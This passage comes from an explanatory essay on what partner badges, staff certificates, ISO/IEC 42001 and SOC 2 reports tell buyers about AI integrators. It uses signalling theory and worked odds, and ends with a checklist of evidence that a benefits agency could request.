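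| An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages its AI | Whether a particular system gives correct answers |
| A security audit report | Whether a firm's security measures meet set criteria | Whether an attacker could still get in |
| An independent test of the system | How the finished system handled chosen cases | How it will handle other cases, or behave after an update |

### Partner tiers and certificates

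Anthropic's *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026) gives exact entry requirements for its three tiers.

| Requirement | Select | Preferred | Global Premier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified staff who have used Claude in the past 90 days | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Customers with live systems | 2 | 15 | 100, in at least three regions |
| Published customer stories | 1 | 3 | 15 |
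| Joint business plan with named executive sponsors | No | No | Yes |

None of these requirements concerns safety or failures. A customer counts if its system is live, whether or not the system gives good answers. A Global Premier firm with 100 such customers needs only 15 of them to praise it in public, so the other 85 could all be dissatisfied. Anthropic says it applies the same requirements to small and large firms, but a ten-person firm can't have 100 certified staff, however good its work is.

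The tiers do measure experience, which has some value because a firm that has put 100 systems into service has had many chances to learn from its mistakes. Anthropic also keeps tier status separate from its rewards for bringing in new business, so a partner cannot reach a higher tier through referrals alone.

OpenAI's programme counts sales as well as skill and experience towards its Select, Advanced and Elite tiers. OpenAI (2026) gives no thresholds. In CRN's *OpenAI Unveils Partner Program, $150M Investment; Channel Chief Sees ‘Massive Opportunity’ Ahead*, the programme's leader, Colleen Kapase, says that a firm must first earn a specialisation, such as cybersecurity or agents. OpenAI then looks at how many sales opportunities the two companies share and how many projects the firm has delivered. Elite firms also need training from OpenAI's forward-deployed engineers. Kapase expects to add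 data on customer satisfaction "over time", but neither she nor OpenAI's announcement mentions a safety record.

However, the *Claude Partner Network Agreement* lets Anthropic expel a firm that breaks the usage policy in a way that creates a safety risk. It also requires partners to tell Anthropic immediately about any investigation, complaint or lawsuit connected with their work in the programme. This could give Anthropic a useful record of failures, but the partner owes the information to Anthropic, not to its own clients.

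The agreement also requires the partner to defend Anthropic against claims arising from its projects in the programme, except where Anthropic directly caused the problem. A client who sees Anthropic's name on a badge might instead assume that Anthropic vouches for the firm's work.

The engineering firm Gorilla Logic became a Select partner in October 2026. Its chief executive said clients wanted help using Claude in a way that their security and IT teams "will sign off on", as Sugue (2026) reports in *Anthropic names Gorilla Logic as Claude services partner*. The firm may well be good at that, but Select status does not require a security review.

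Certificates for individual staff are more rigorous. Anthropic offers four, including one for engineers who build applications and an advanced one for architects that covers governance and evaluation. Candidates prove their identity and sit a supervised exam, according to Anthropic's *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work*. Passing the exam is much better evidence of knowledge than attending a course.

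In an interview with Millward (2026), *Anthropic’s Corfield On AI Skills, Partner Growth, Enterprise Adoption*, Anthropic's head of partnerships, Steve Corfield, says he wants the certificates to be "the proof that somebody can deploy AI safely". An exam can show that an engineer knows why an agent needs narrow permissions, but not that she will insist on them when a client is in a hurry to launch. Three of the four certificates are also at foundation level, and what people learned for the exam soon goes out of date. OpenAI releases a major model about every six weeks, according to Kapase.

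### Management standards and security audits

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, control its suppliers and keep improving. A certification body audits the organisation against these requirements and typically issues a three-year certificate, with yearly checks.

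A careful integrator would do most of these things anyway, and a certificate shows that an outsider has looked for evidence of them. The standard does not set a minimum accuracy or require the auditor to test the answers a system gives claimants. A certificate also covers only its stated scope, so one for a consultancy's internal tools does not cover the systems that the consultancy builds for clients. A certificate does not prove that a system complies with the EU AI Act.

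American clients often ask for a SOC 2 report on a company's security, which an accounting firm writes under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the company's security measures on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, so it is stronger evidence. The company decides whether the audit also covers matters such as privacy and availability.

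A SOC 2 report lists exceptions, which are cases where a security measure did not work as the company had described. A client who sees only the SOC 2 logo misses these pages, which are the most useful. Even a clean report has limits, because the auditor mostly checks that the company carries out its security measures. A report on Lilli could truthfully have recorded that McKinsey ran its scans, even though they missed the flaw that CodeWall found.

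An independent test of the finished system comes closest to showing the benefits agency what it needs to know. It is also the signal that goes out of date most easily, because the results may no longer apply once the model or the instructions change.

### When does a badge tell a buyer anything?

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained why employers might value a degree even if students learned nothing useful from it. A degree is a sign of ability if able students find it easier to earn than other students do. Similarly, a partner badge is informative only if good firms find it easier to earn than poor firms do.

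Suppose a market has 100 integrators, 50 good and 50 poor, and 90% of the good firms and 80% of the poor ones hold a certain badge. Then 45 good firms and 40 poor ones have the badge. A client who picks one of these 85 firms at random has a 53% chance of getting a good one, compared with 50% if the client ignores badges.

The general rule is

odds after seeing the badge = odds before × (share of good firms with it ÷ share of poor firms with it).

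Here the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, so the badge barely changes the odds. If an independent test passed systems from 90% of the good firms but only 20% of the poor ones, the ratio would be 4.5, and a client who chose a firm that passed would have a 45 in 55 chance, or 82%, of getting a good one.

Not having the common badge is more informative than having it. Only five of the 15 firms without it are good, so the chance that such a firm is good falls to 33%. A client could reasonably ask such a firm why it has no badge, though a small or new firm may lack one for reasons unrelated to quality.

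A second badge may add almost nothing, because a large consultancy can use the same staff numbers and sales force to qualify with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the two badges were instead unrelated and had the same pass rates, a firm with both would have a 56% chance of being good.

Nobody knows the real shares of good and poor firms with each badge. Anthropic's requirements reward volume, which a poor firm with good salespeople can produce. The developers could make their tiers more informative by counting serious failures, or by surveying a random sample of customers instead of letting partners choose satisfied ones. Corfield mentions a customer success score and a view of "deployment quality", but neither is among the published requirements.

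A label can also be more useful if it can show a poor rating. Pfeuffer, a psychologist, showed people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with a traffic-light label for trustworthiness. The higher the rating, the more they trusted the product and the more they thought it was worth. A partner tier has no equivalent of a red light, because a firm that does badly either keeps its badge or disappears from the directory.

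Some signals inherently cost an unreliable firm more than a reliable one. Suppose an integrator offers to pay up to £1 million if its system fails seriously. The offer's expected cost is up to £10,000 for a reliable firm with a 1% chance of such a failure, and up to £100,000 for an unreliable firm with a 10% chance. The unreliable firm would have to charge more or refuse to make the offer, so the offer helps a client tell the two apart, as long as the firm could pay.

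### Who will check the checkers?

Few clients can judge whether an AI test was any good. The British government wants a recognised profession to do this for them, and in September 2025 it published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance. Britain had an estimated 524 firms selling such services, but clients had no easy way to tell good ones from bad. The firms also struggled to find skilled staff and to get enough information about the systems they assessed.

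The government decided to start with the people who do assurance work. It planned to bring together professional and standards bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills an assurer needs, as steps toward professional certification or registration. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with applications due to open in spring 2026.

Other bodies had already taken narrower steps. In July 2025 the international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the organisations that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001. The same year, ISACA, an association for technology auditors, began offering a certificate in AI auditing.

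Despite progress since then, *Closing the AI Trust Gap* still found no agreed way in July 2026 to assess whether an AI system, or its integration into a product, does more good than harm. Two competent, honest assurers could therefore reach different verdicts on the same benefits assistant if one counted wrong answers and the other counted complaints.

Unlike partner badges, a professional register could make membership depend partly on a person's record. Doctors and accountants, for example, can lose their registration after a complaint from someone they harmed. For AI assurers, that would require a regulator with power over whoever does the work, which the accounting regulator lacked in the case of Deloitte's Canadian health plan.

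Registration would not remove conflicts of interest, because even a qualified assurer may want more work from the company it assesses. The public seems to care about this. Interviewees in Scharowski et al.'s study wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they certify, and those in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) most liked the idea of labels from an unbiased outside authority.

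### What a buyer could ask for

Until clients can rely on such a profession, an agency choosing an integrator for its benefits assistant can ask for evidence that a poor firm would have trouble supplying:

- A trial on questions the integrator has never seen. The agency's caseworkers would write them, along with the right answers, and would include some that the assistant ought to refuse or pass to a person.
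- Test results for the exact version the integrator will deliver, with every failure and what the firm did about it. The agency should know who ran the tests and whether they gain from the launch.
- A list of all the firm's similar projects from the past three years, from which the agency picks whom to call. If 20 of 100 customers are unhappy, the firm can easily find five happy ones to recommend. Five that the agency picks at random have a 68% chance of including at least one unhappy customer.
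- An account of serious failures and abandoned projects, with clients' names removed if necessary. A firm that has built dozens of systems and reports no failures probably isn't looking for them.
- The names of the people who will do the work, their certificates and the dates they earned them, and a promise to consult the agency before replacing anyone.
- The scope of any ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the full security report, including the exceptions.
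- A written list of what the firm receives from the developer. Anthropic's partners already have to tell a government client in writing before they use the programme's funding or other benefits on its project.
- A liability cap high enough that the firm would lose money on a serious failure.

A large consultancy might refuse some of these requests from a small agency, and confidentiality will sometimes be a genuine reason. The trial is the hardest to refuse for that reason, because it needs no other client's data. Caseworkers could write a few dozen questions in a day or two, and the trial would test the system that claimants will use.
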